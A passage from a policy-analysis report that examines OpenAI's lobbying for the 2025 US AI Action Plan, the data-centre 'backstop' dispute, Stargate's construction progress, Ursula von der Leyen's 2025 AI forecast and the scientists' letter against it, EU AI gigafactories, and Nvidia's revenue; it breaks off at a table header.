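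If the courts rejected fair use, American developers could still buy licences for the data, as OpenAI already had from several publishers. Lehane's argument overlooks this option and assumes they would lose the data. Licences might be very expensive, and small companies might not be able to afford them, so there is still a real argument about competitiveness.

Lehane's export proposal concerned the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move more countries into the top one, leaving China in the bottom. He also wanted to abolish the national caps on computing power and persuade other governments to ban Huawei's chips. He described this both as winning the world over to "democratic AI" and, in commercial terms, as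 a matter of "Total Addressable Market".

On data centres and energy, Lehane wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting for AI projects and would go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party if the United States didn't move quickly. He wanted faster environmental reviews, special economic zones, new transmission lines, and priority for data-centre projects in the queue for turbines and transformers. He also supported financing construction through a sovereign wealth fund, government purchases and guarantees, tax credits, and loans, all of which he said the administration had already proposed.

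Finally, Lehane asked federal agencies to use more AI. He said security approval for a cloud product took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. He also wanted the government to pay for models trained on classified data. In support, he pointed to China's ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and armed forces. Of his five claims about China, this one best matches the findings of Luong and other specialists, who found that Chinese policy is mostly about adoption. Greater federal use of AI would also increase OpenAI's sales more directly than his other requests.

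### What the administration adopted

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025, along with several executive orders. AGORA's database of AI laws and policies includes the main text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The table compares the plan and some later decisions with OpenAI's requests.

| OpenAI's request | What the administration did | Did it already lean that way? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers from state AI laws | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI money; in December 2025, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court | Yes |
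| Protect training on copyrighted works | Left it out of the plan | Trump was sympathetic in public |
| Keep the three-tier export rule, with changes | Dropped the rule in May 2025; set up a programme to export complete American AI systems | In favour of exports, against the rule |
| Speed up permits and make sites available | Did both | Yes, as had Biden |
| Loans, guarantees and tax credits for data centres | Allowed for them in a July 2025 order; ruled out a backstop in November | Partly |
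| Use more AI in government | Told agencies to give staff access to frontier models; sped up security approvals | Yes |

Congress refused to limit state AI laws as much as the White House wanted. Republicans had tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into that summer's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes the plan's funding threat as another way of discouraging states from regulating. The threat is fairly mild, because the White House also said in the plan that it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws. An executive order can't override state laws, which is what OpenAI asked for. Lehane had conceded in a footnote that this would take an act of Congress.

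In his speech launching the AI Action Plan, Trump said that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, and that China wasn't paying. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument. But the plan itself didn't address copyright, and the White House left the matter to the courts.

The table shows a good deal of agreement, but that is poor evidence that OpenAI wrote the policy. Trump had signed an order making "global dominance" in AI the national policy seven weeks before Lehane wrote, and Lehane quoted it at the top of his submission. Other companies also wanted relief from state laws. A roundup by Just Security found that Google and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, had raised the same worry about a patchwork of rules. Biden had ordered agencies to find federal sites for data centres a week before Stargate was announced. OpenAI's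 requests on the export rule and copyright were the two that departed most from the administration's existing position or asked it to enter a new dispute, and neither made it into the plan.

OpenAI may still have had influence that its published documents don't record. Altman and other AI executives met Biden's officials in September 2024 to discuss data centres, four months before Biden's order on federal sites. In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane said that Trump's team had been "incredibly accessible". Private conversations with officials who already agree with a company can change the details of a policy a lot while leaving little record.

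The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) fits Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI. Trump calls American dominance a "national security imperative" at the start, but the policies that follow don't mention AGI. David Sacks wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had turned out wrong. In the plan, the White House also told the intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects, which would have been useful in 2017, when Altman told officials about a Chinese AGI project he couldn't substantiate.

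OpenAI seems to have noticed what its audience wanted. On 27 October, Lehane, by then the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote to the same office again (Lehane, 2025). He mentioned AGI only when stating OpenAI's mission and based his case on an "electron gap" with China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. He asked for a national target of 100 new gigawatts a year.

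The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. The electricity gap does exist, and the figures are much easier to check than claims about AGI. However, they somewhat overstate China's lead, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind. A gigawatt of gas turbines running day and night generates several times as much electricity over a year as a gigawatt of solar or wind.

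### The backstop

In the October letter, Lehane also asked for the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to be extended to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid. Congress created this tax credit in 2022 to bring chip factories back to the United States. It refunds part of the cost of building and equipping them, and Congress had just raised the rate from 25% to 35%. Lehane put Stargate's planned investment at over $400 billion in the next three years. If all of that had qualified at the full rate, the credit would have been worth $140 billion to the data centres' owners. Some costs wouldn't have qualified, but even half that sum would have been one of the largest subsidies ever given to a single project.

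Few people noticed the request until the following week. On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a conference that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the company's data centres. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler 2025) quotes her describing it as a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen".

A backstop is a government promise to cover losses if a borrower can't pay, and it can be worth a lot without costing the government anything upfront. For example, if a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, lenders worried about failure might charge 9% interest, but only 5% with a government guarantee, which would save the company $400 million a year. If there is a one-in-five chance that the company fails, and the building and its ageing chips would then sell for half of what it owes, the government's expected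 loss is a fifth of $5 billion, or $1 billion. Officials don't have to ask Congress for money when they make the guarantee, which is part of the attraction and also why people distrust these arrangements.

After swift criticism, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point (Dataconomy, 2025). The next day Sacks wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and offered help with permits and power generation instead. Altman then posted that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres (Tom's Hardware, 2025). He also said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025), and that the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. On 7 November,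 unnamed officials told reporters that a backstop was not under consideration (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Altman's denial is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March submission, in which Lehane supported "government offtake and guarantees" for AI infrastructure, as well as tax credits, loans and other forms of "credit enhancement", meaning measures that reduce a lender's risk. He said capital was a particular problem for newcomers competing with the established cloud companies, and OpenAI was the most prominent newcomer. However, he was endorsing ideas for the whole industry that he attributed to the administration, and by guarantees he may have meant promises to buy computing power. His October letter asked for loan guarantees only for manufacturers. Even so, Friar's remark was much closer to the company's written position than the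 retractions were.

Administration officials dismissed the idea of a backstop in November, although the administration's own July order on data-centre permits allowed one. The order told the Commerce Department to start a programme of financial support for large data-centre projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, tax incentives and purchase agreements.

Sacks also wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, "others will take its place." Someone can therefore believe that the country must beat China and still see no reason to rescue OpenAI. In the calculation for the $10 billion grant, the benefit depended on how much the money raised the country's chance of building AGI first. If four other American companies are about as close to AGI, a guarantee for OpenAI raises that chance very little. The race claim is a much better argument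 for helping the industry than for helping a particular company, unless that company is far ahead or the others would fail along with it.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, was worried about that kind of joint failure. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published on 18 November, she asked the White House what help it was planning and whether it would use the chip credit for AI companies. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar it took in. She suspected a strategy of borrowing so much, in deals with so many other companies, that the government would have to step in. She slightly overstates the October request by describing it as seeking loan guarantees that could support data centres. Lehane had asked for guarantees for manufacturers of supplies such as transformers and metals.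 But her main point doesn't depend on what OpenAI asked for, because even if Sacks promised that there would be no bailout, a later administration facing a financial crisis could quickly break that promise.

### Public money and private money

The federal money easiest to trace to OpenAI is small by industry standards. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, which is 0.04% of the sum announced for Stargate. A month later it gave contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, so claims made only by OpenAI can't explain its award. In August OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for the first year, which brought in almost no revenue but made the product available to many federal employees.

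Tax changes in the July 2025 budget law helped more, though they weren't written for AI alone. They let businesses deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it. A company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion in the first year at the 21% corporate tax rate. It would eventually have saved the same amount anyway, but it gets the money sooner. Compared with spreading the deduction evenly over five years, and assuming 5% interest, that is worth a little under $200 million. The benefit goes mainly to profitable companies that own the hardware. OpenAI was losing too much money to owe much tax, and Oracle owns the hardware at most of the Stargate sites.

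In October 2025 the Energy Department also guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for AEP, a large utility, to rebuild transmission lines in Ohio and four other states. All of AEP's customers use those lines, so it would be unfair to count the loan as a subsidy to AI, although data centres are a big reason utilities need stronger lines.

OpenAI's most visible gain was land. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced it was leasing land at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, to an affiliate of SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports that the site had been on a list of 16 federal properties the department offered to technology companies. In August, OpenAI (2026) signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, on a mix of federal and private land, and thanked the administration. Other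 developers got federal sites too. The American Nuclear Society's *Private-sector data center plans advance for Paducah and Savannah River sites* describes a privately funded project of more than $100 billion at a similar plant in Kentucky.

American taxpayers do not seem to be paying for the Ohio construction. SB Energy has agreed to pay for faster clean-up of the uranium site and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The gas power plants will use $33.3 billion that Japan promised in a trade agreement with Trump. Japan had arranged to provide much of the money under that agreement through state-backed lenders, so the project does involve public money, and the Japanese public may bear a good part of the risk. This is odd for a policy that its supporters justify by national security, although Japan is an ally.

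Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the land, power supply and buildings for the project's first 4.25 gigawatts, with an option to do the same for the other 3.75 (SB Energy, 2026). If OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant is found and SB Energy has to sell, Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion of the lost value, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). This is roughly the backstop Friar had described nine months earlier, except that a chip maker is providing it. Unlike taxpayers, Nvidia stands to sell hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment for the site, which will contain only Nvidia's equipment.

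Lenders had been unwilling to finance OpenAI cheaply based on its own promises. Longport's *A year after the White House press conference* reports that after the event, OpenAI's staff toured the country looking for sites to develop themselves and found that borrowing would be very expensive. A tenant with better credit, such as Oracle, could sign the lease and pass the capacity on to OpenAI for much less. The article is a republished news story and not the best source, but OpenAI's later deals fit its account. If lenders had taken the claim that AGI was very, very close at face value, they should have been competing to lend to the company most likely to build it, but they wanted Oracle's signature, and later Nvidia's.

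### How much of Stargate exists

In the October 2025 letter, Lehane said that six new and existing sites brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly 7 gigawatts, and that by the end of the year the partners would have secured the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, ahead of schedule. "Secured" meant they had made plans and signed agreements. Building takes longer, and the seven American sites that Epoch AI tracks were at very different stages of construction in 2026.

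| Site | Planned capacity (gigawatts) | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | About 0.3 running in April 2026; nearly complete in November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Construction well under way in October |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Under construction, no computing power online, in July |
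| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundation work in spring |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundation work in spring |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared by spring |

The spring figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which first gave double the correct figure for the capacity running at Abilene and was corrected on 23 April. The later figures for Milam County and New Mexico come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In April, about 3% of the planned capacity was running. The Pike County campus would nearly double the total, but OpenAI did not call it a Stargate site when it signed the lease, and the first 0.8 gigawatts there are not due until 2028.

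By November, Oracle was reporting that the Abilene data centre was nearly complete and that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there (UA.News' *Oracle says OpenAI contract is fully funded*). This is the best support for Son's prediction, because he was promoting the data centre in January 2025 and within two years OpenAI had used it to train a model that its president considers AGI. Anyone who doesn't accept that Astra is AGI will think Son was early, and the disagreement can't be settled because he gave neither a date nor a definition.

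The amount spent so far is harder to establish. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* puts the New Mexico and Shackelford County sites at about $60 billion each, and Epoch AI estimates $32.5 billion for Milam County. These figures work out at $27 billion to $30 billion a gigawatt, so a finished Abilene would cost around $35 billion. OpenAI's totals from October 2025 come to nearly $60 billion a gigawatt, which would put Abilene at about $70 billion. Abilene, the one nearly finished site, would therefore account for between 7% and 14% of the $500 billion, with almost half of the four years gone. Total spending must be higher, because the partners have been building at the other sites too. They may have spent the first $100 billion, but they certainly did not spend it immediately.

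Financing is further along than construction. Oracle raised $20 billion in November 2026, about half from selling shares and half from borrowing, and declared its OpenAI contract fully funded. The statement covers only Oracle's part, and Oracle made it when its shareholders were nervous about how much the company depended on OpenAI. Oracle's shares rose 3.3% that evening.

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped an expansion that would have brought the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts, and its executive Sachin Katti said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. Microsoft took the neighbouring site. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares the Stargate sites unfavourably with those of OpenAI's competitors. Stargate's developers decided to build their own power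 plants because the wait for a grid connection in places like Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as many as seven. None of the five largest operating data centres in Kiplinger's November list belonged to Stargate, but Kiplinger expects Stargate's New Mexico and Shackelford County sites to be the two largest in the world in 2030.

Several of the remaining obstacles are local, and federal officials have limited power over them. Lordstown has banned further data centres, and residents have opposed the one in Michigan. For two months in 2026, Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centres. When it resumed in November, it permitted 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines at the Shackelford County site, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Gina Hinojosa, who becomes governor in January 2027, campaigned on pausing all such permits, but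 says she can't stop data centres that already have permits.

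## Ursula von der Leyen's 2025 forecast and the EU budget

Ursula von der Leyen made her forecast as president of the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws and proposes its budget, not as an AI developer with a model to sell. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), she said that during the negotiations for the current budget, people had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She didn't say who "we" were, what approaching human reasoning would look like, or where either date came from.

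The EU's current seven-year budget covers 2021 to 2027, and von der Leyen was arguing about the next one. She said officials had committed 90% of the current budget at the start, in what she called a different world, and that less than 4% was flexible. She wanted to leave more of the next budget open so that the EU could respond to unforeseen events. Her first example was AI, and her second was storms, floods and heatwaves.

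Her conclusion doesn't depend on the new date being right. If the expected date really moved from 2050 to 2026 in about five years, such forecasts are a poor basis for fixing budgets up to 2034. Her case would be weaker if she could be sure of the forecast, because there would be less to gain from waiting. Suppose the EU has €10 billion to spend on either AI or flood defences, and each euro returns €1.50 if it goes to whichever turns out to matter more and 50 cents if it goes to the other. If the two are equally likely to matter more, officials who choose now can expect €10 billion back, while officials who wait until they know get €15 billion. If they are already 90% sure that AI will matter more, choosing now returns an expected €14 billion, so waiting gains them only €1 billion, and if they are certain, it gains them nothing.

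An official can be sure that powerful AI is coming but have no idea what it will make worth buying. Waiting also has drawbacks that the example leaves out, because a region can't start on a railway until it knows the money is available.

### Where the forecast came from

Von der Leyen had made a weaker version of the claim in a speech at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, when she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In May she said "we" instead of "some" and moved the deadline slightly, from early 2026 to any time that year.

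The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind the May sentence. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations. According to ICCL, these were statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman.

The Italian news site L'Indipendente gives a longer list of experts. Its article *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, which links to the Commission's reply, says that the Commission answered after about three months, cited its staff's professional knowledge and a review of the scientific literature, and named four experts. The fourth was the scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has no AI product to sell. The headline accuses the Commission of officially lining up with Big Tech, so the article's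 author had no reason to add an independent scientist to the list.

If L'Indipendente is right, the Commission relied on three people with a large financial interest in the answer and one, Bengio, without, and the people who publicised the reply left out his name because it didn't suit their argument. Bengio's exact words would still matter, because a scientist can think that human-level AI might come within a few years, and that governments should prepare for it, without expecting it next year.

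If the Commission was relying on what Amodei wrote in 2024, von der Leyen kept his earliest date, 2026, and left out his caveat that the date could also be much later.

The list may also not show what the speechwriters had actually read. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that, according to ICCL, ChatGPT had generated at least one link in a Commission reply to a request for documents. L'Indipendente identifies it as the reply about the forecast. ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the Commission had broken its own guidelines on using AI in public documents. The link suggests that someone at the Commission used a chatbot to look for sources, and may well have done so after ICCL asked for them. In that case, officials would have put the list together months after the speech to justify the forecast.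 The phrase "some expect" in the February speech is better evidence that von der Leyen's staff had picked up the claim from other people, because she said it before anyone had challenged her.

### The scientists' letter

ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen on 10 November 2025. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists their fields as cognitive science, computer science, ethics, psychology and sociology.

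*AI a velká očekávání (4)*, a Czech blog post from the same month, reprints part of the letter. The signatories call the forecast "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe the executives' remarks as marketing driven by profit and ideology rather than "empirical evidence and formal proof". They say that repeating such remarks without checking them damages Europe's reputation as a source of reliable knowledge and feeds a speculative bubble. L'Indipendente also quotes the argument that Commission staff, who have to judge AI companies' claims about their products in order to regulate them, will find this harder when their own president repeats those claims.

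Nobody can formally prove a forecast, so no forecaster could meet that part of the standard. The letter ended with more modest demands. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, the signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, examine marketing claims about AI carefully, and seek impartial scientific evidence.

People also argued about the signatories. Lapra, a commenter on a technology forum, listed 15 of them, mostly academics in AI and related fields, and pointed out that such people stand to benefit from excitement about AI, so complaining about hype goes against their interest. Others replied that several signatories were committed political critics of the field, who could be expected to sign. Both points seem right, but neither helps much in judging the forecast.

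A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson said that AI was progressing faster than older forecasts suggested, and that plans should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago. The spokesperson added, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios."

The reply is partly right, because von der Leyen said "approach" and some summaries of the dispute, including MLex's, reported this as reaching human-level reasoning. The letter is more careful and says "nearing". But her statement that "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction with a date, whatever the spokesperson called it. If she had wanted to describe several scenarios, she would have mentioned more than one.

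### InvestAI and the gigafactories

Two of the signatories were Kris Shrishak, a fellow at ICCL, and Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), they go further and say that the Commission has built the executives' speculation into its policies and that taxpayers are bearing the cost.

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the EU's biggest AI programme, before the budget speech. She did so in Paris in February 2025, in the speech that contained "some expect". InvestAI was supposed to bring €200 billion into AI in Europe. Companies had pledged €150 billion, and the EU was to add €50 billion. Fortune reported that more than 60 companies had made pledges, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral.

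The sentence in May therefore can't have produced InvestAI, but the claim behind it may have contributed, because von der Leyen made it in the opening lines of the Paris speech. She also spoke of a global race, but rejected the view that the United States and China had already got ahead, saying that the race was "far from over" and that leadership was still open. Unlike OpenAI, she concluded that Europe should concentrate on using AI in industry and in work that needs specialised knowledge, which is closer to China's published plans than to a race to build AGI.

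AGI first appears in the policy in April, in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025). In its section on "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, the Commission says it expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence", which it describes as matching human capabilities. It gives no date or source for this. It adds that leading the next wave will take far more computing power than Europe has. The best existing European sites had up to 25,000 advanced AI chips, and each gigafactory was to have more than 100,000. The Commission also says that advancing towards AGI means helping European companies grow.

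Shrishak and Birhane are right to point to a policy document that cites the claim in the passage asking for the money. The American cases lack this kind of evidence. But the Commission also said the gigafactories would make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers after the pandemic and recent geopolitical shocks, and give researchers and small companies access to computing power they couldn't buy themselves. These reasons would support building some large centres even if AGI were fifty years away, while the expectation of AGI mainly supports making them so big.

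The EU's planned AI gigafactories aren't very big by the standards of a race to AGI. AI chips of the 2025 generation need roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking, so a site with 100,000 of them would draw 0.15 to 0.2 gigawatts. OpenAI's site at Abilene will draw 1.2 gigawatts.

The schedule doesn't look like a response to an emergency either:

| | Commission's plan, April 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
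|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
| Formal call for bids | Last quarter of 2025 | Opened 30 July 2026 |
| Deadline for bids | None given | First 12 November 2026; now 3 December for one part and 4 February 2027 for the other |
| Money | €20 billion, public and private | Up to €10 billion public, with about €20 billion private hoped for |
| Chips per site | More than 100,000 | At least three to four times as many as Europe's largest AI factories |
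| Start of operations | None given | Within 18 months of selection in early 2027 |

The details of the call come from *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. The public total comes from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the later deadline so that national governments could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, EuroHPC JU, 2026).

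When the European Commission informally asked for proposals in 2025, it received 77, covering 60 sites in 16 countries. A 2026 news story, reposted by CCStartup before the formal call opened, reported that about ten groups were likely to bid. It also reported that only two of the five sites then planned could get money before 2028, and that at least two groups were reconsidering because the project might shrink. Maria Nowicka of the think tank Interface told the reporter she had lost count of the delays.

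The EU has not yet paid for any gigafactory. It plans to pay by buying computing time from the winning groups, which it has not yet chosen. EuroHPC expects most of the public money to come from the next EU budget, and the sites to be running by the second half of 2028 if all goes to plan. A government that truly expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, and thought it needed its own computing power by then, would have moved faster.

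Money has gone into the smaller "AI factories", supercomputing centres that give researchers and start-ups access to AI chips. EuroHPC was overseeing 19 of them by July 2026. In Paris, von der Leyen said the EU was investing €10 billion in AI factories and called this the largest public investment in AI in the world. Two months later, in the Action Plan, the Commission said the €10 billion covered both supercomputers and AI factories from 2021 to 2027. Some of that money was therefore for computers the EU had planned before the AI factories existed and before the Commission was talking about human reasoning.

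Shrishak and Birhane also cite smaller costs. The Commission told one of them that GPT@EC, its own generative AI project, would cost about €7 million over three years. The project runs on cloud contracts under which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. Those payments are fair grounds for complaint about dependence on American companies, but they aren't a cost of von der Leyen's forecast, which came later. The electricity example is stronger. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. If AI turns out less useful than officials expect, Irish households will have shared their grid with unneeded data centres.

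### The 2028–2034 budget

In July 2025 the Commission proposed the budget that von der Leyen had been preparing for in her May speech. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she called it a €2 trillion budget for a new era, "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent". Euronews (2025) reports that the Commission wanted to cut the number of programmes from 52 to 16 and leave some of the money unallocated.

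Von der Leyen had argued for this flexibility in May, with AI as her leading example. In July, according to Euronews, she based her case on a run of crises that included sabotage of infrastructure and Donald Trump's tariffs. She had already needed to ask the EU's 27 national leaders for extra money halfway through her first term. "Each time, it was extremely difficult to react fast," she said. Her May speech lists the same emergencies, from the pandemic to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and its argument for flexibility would hold without the two sentences on AI. She had wanted a more flexible budget for years because of the crises she had dealt with, and the AI forecast was a striking way to argue for it.

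The forecast may have had more influence as a claim for others to repeat. Shrishak and Birhane write that Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in a speech on digital sovereignty that machines now surpassed people in intelligence for the first time. They say he gave no evidence and endorsed Huang. It is impossible to say whether he got the idea from Huang, the Commission or his own use of ChatGPT.

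### How the forecast held up

With less than a month of 2026 left, AI can do some kinds of reasoning better than nearly everyone alive. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof is that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a computer checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, appeared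 the same month.

Finding a proof like that is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word, but the agents didn't do it the way a person would. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours could put in up to 880,000 hours, or about a century without a break, and a computer could check whether their result was correct, which isn't possible for most work that needs reasoning.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by estimating how long tasks would take a skilled person and finding the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, two months before the budget speech, that length was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for the best public models, on new and harder tasks. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that can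 be checked. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch AI is one small organisation with high standards, so other employers might have been more satisfied, but most of the faults it found were in reasoning, or at least in judgement.

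Von der Leyen's forecast came true as worded. AI approached human reasoning in 2026 and surpassed it in mathematics. But "approach" is a very easy standard to meet. It could also have described the models of May 2025, and someone could cite the Epoch AI results to argue that models were still approaching human reasoning in 2026.

Many people took the forecast to mean that AI would reason as well as people across the board, and in that sense it did not come true. For that, 2050 is still a reasonable estimate. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, assuming that it happens this century, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predicting events) said 2047. Von der Leyen treated 2050 as out of date in 2025, but a year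 later it was still the experts' median estimate, though for a harder question.

Those experts may be underestimating AI progress again. Benjamin Todd, a writer who has been more optimistic about AI progress than most, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

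The letter's description of the forecast as inaccurate has held up poorly. The letter also treated the executives' financial interest as a reason to disregard them, but by Todd's scoring, a reader in 2025 who ignored the executives and trusted the superforecasters would have ended up further from the truth. This may be partly because executives see models months before anyone else does. But one period of fast progress is weak evidence that they forecast well, since people who always predict rapid progress look good whenever progress is rapid. Altman, by his own admission, has been too ambitious about timelines before. Todd could also score only forecasts that were specific enough to check, which excludes the one about "human reasoning".

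The charge that von der Leyen repeated the claim without checking it still holds, because it doesn't depend on what happened in 2026. Better evidence was available by March 2025, when METR published measurements showing that the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. Starting from an hour, that rate gives about eight hours by December 2026. The models did much better than that, but the Commission could have cited the trend, shown the calculation and said how uncertain it was. According to CADE's summary of the letter, no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR's data did support a prediction of rapid progress, so the scientists either missed it too or didn't think it counted.

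Von der Leyen was still listening to chief executives in September 2026, after several of them had called for slower development. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies "tell us that it is time to slow down" on self-improving models. She said that if the people building the technology were clear, governments should be too. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also promised more computing power for Europe, without giving a figure, and spoke of creating "the value that AI has not yet delivered". Unlike in May 2025, she told her listeners that she was relaying executives' views, though she didn't name them.

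## Nvidia and the demand for AI chips

Much of the money that governments and companies spend on AI computing power goes to Nvidia. The company designs the chips that train and run most of the leading models, and pays others, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, $89.0 billion of it from data centres. Revenue rose to $115.8 billion in the next three months, or about $1.3 billion a day, with $107.6 billion from data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's revenue for the whole financial year to January 2025 was $130.5 billion.

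Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to produce its chips. Its sales depend on developers and their funders continuing to think that more chips are worth buying, whether or not AGI arrives. The developers' claims about imminent AGI and competition with China both encourage that belief. If AGI is a few years away, a developer that waits for cheaper chips may be too late, and if two countries are racing to build it, each will want its own chips.

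### What the largest customers spend

The biggest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion. Smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $207 billion on capital investment in their latest quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The table also lists annual targets from Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026).

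| Company | Capital spending in the quarter | Full-year target | Free cash flow in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
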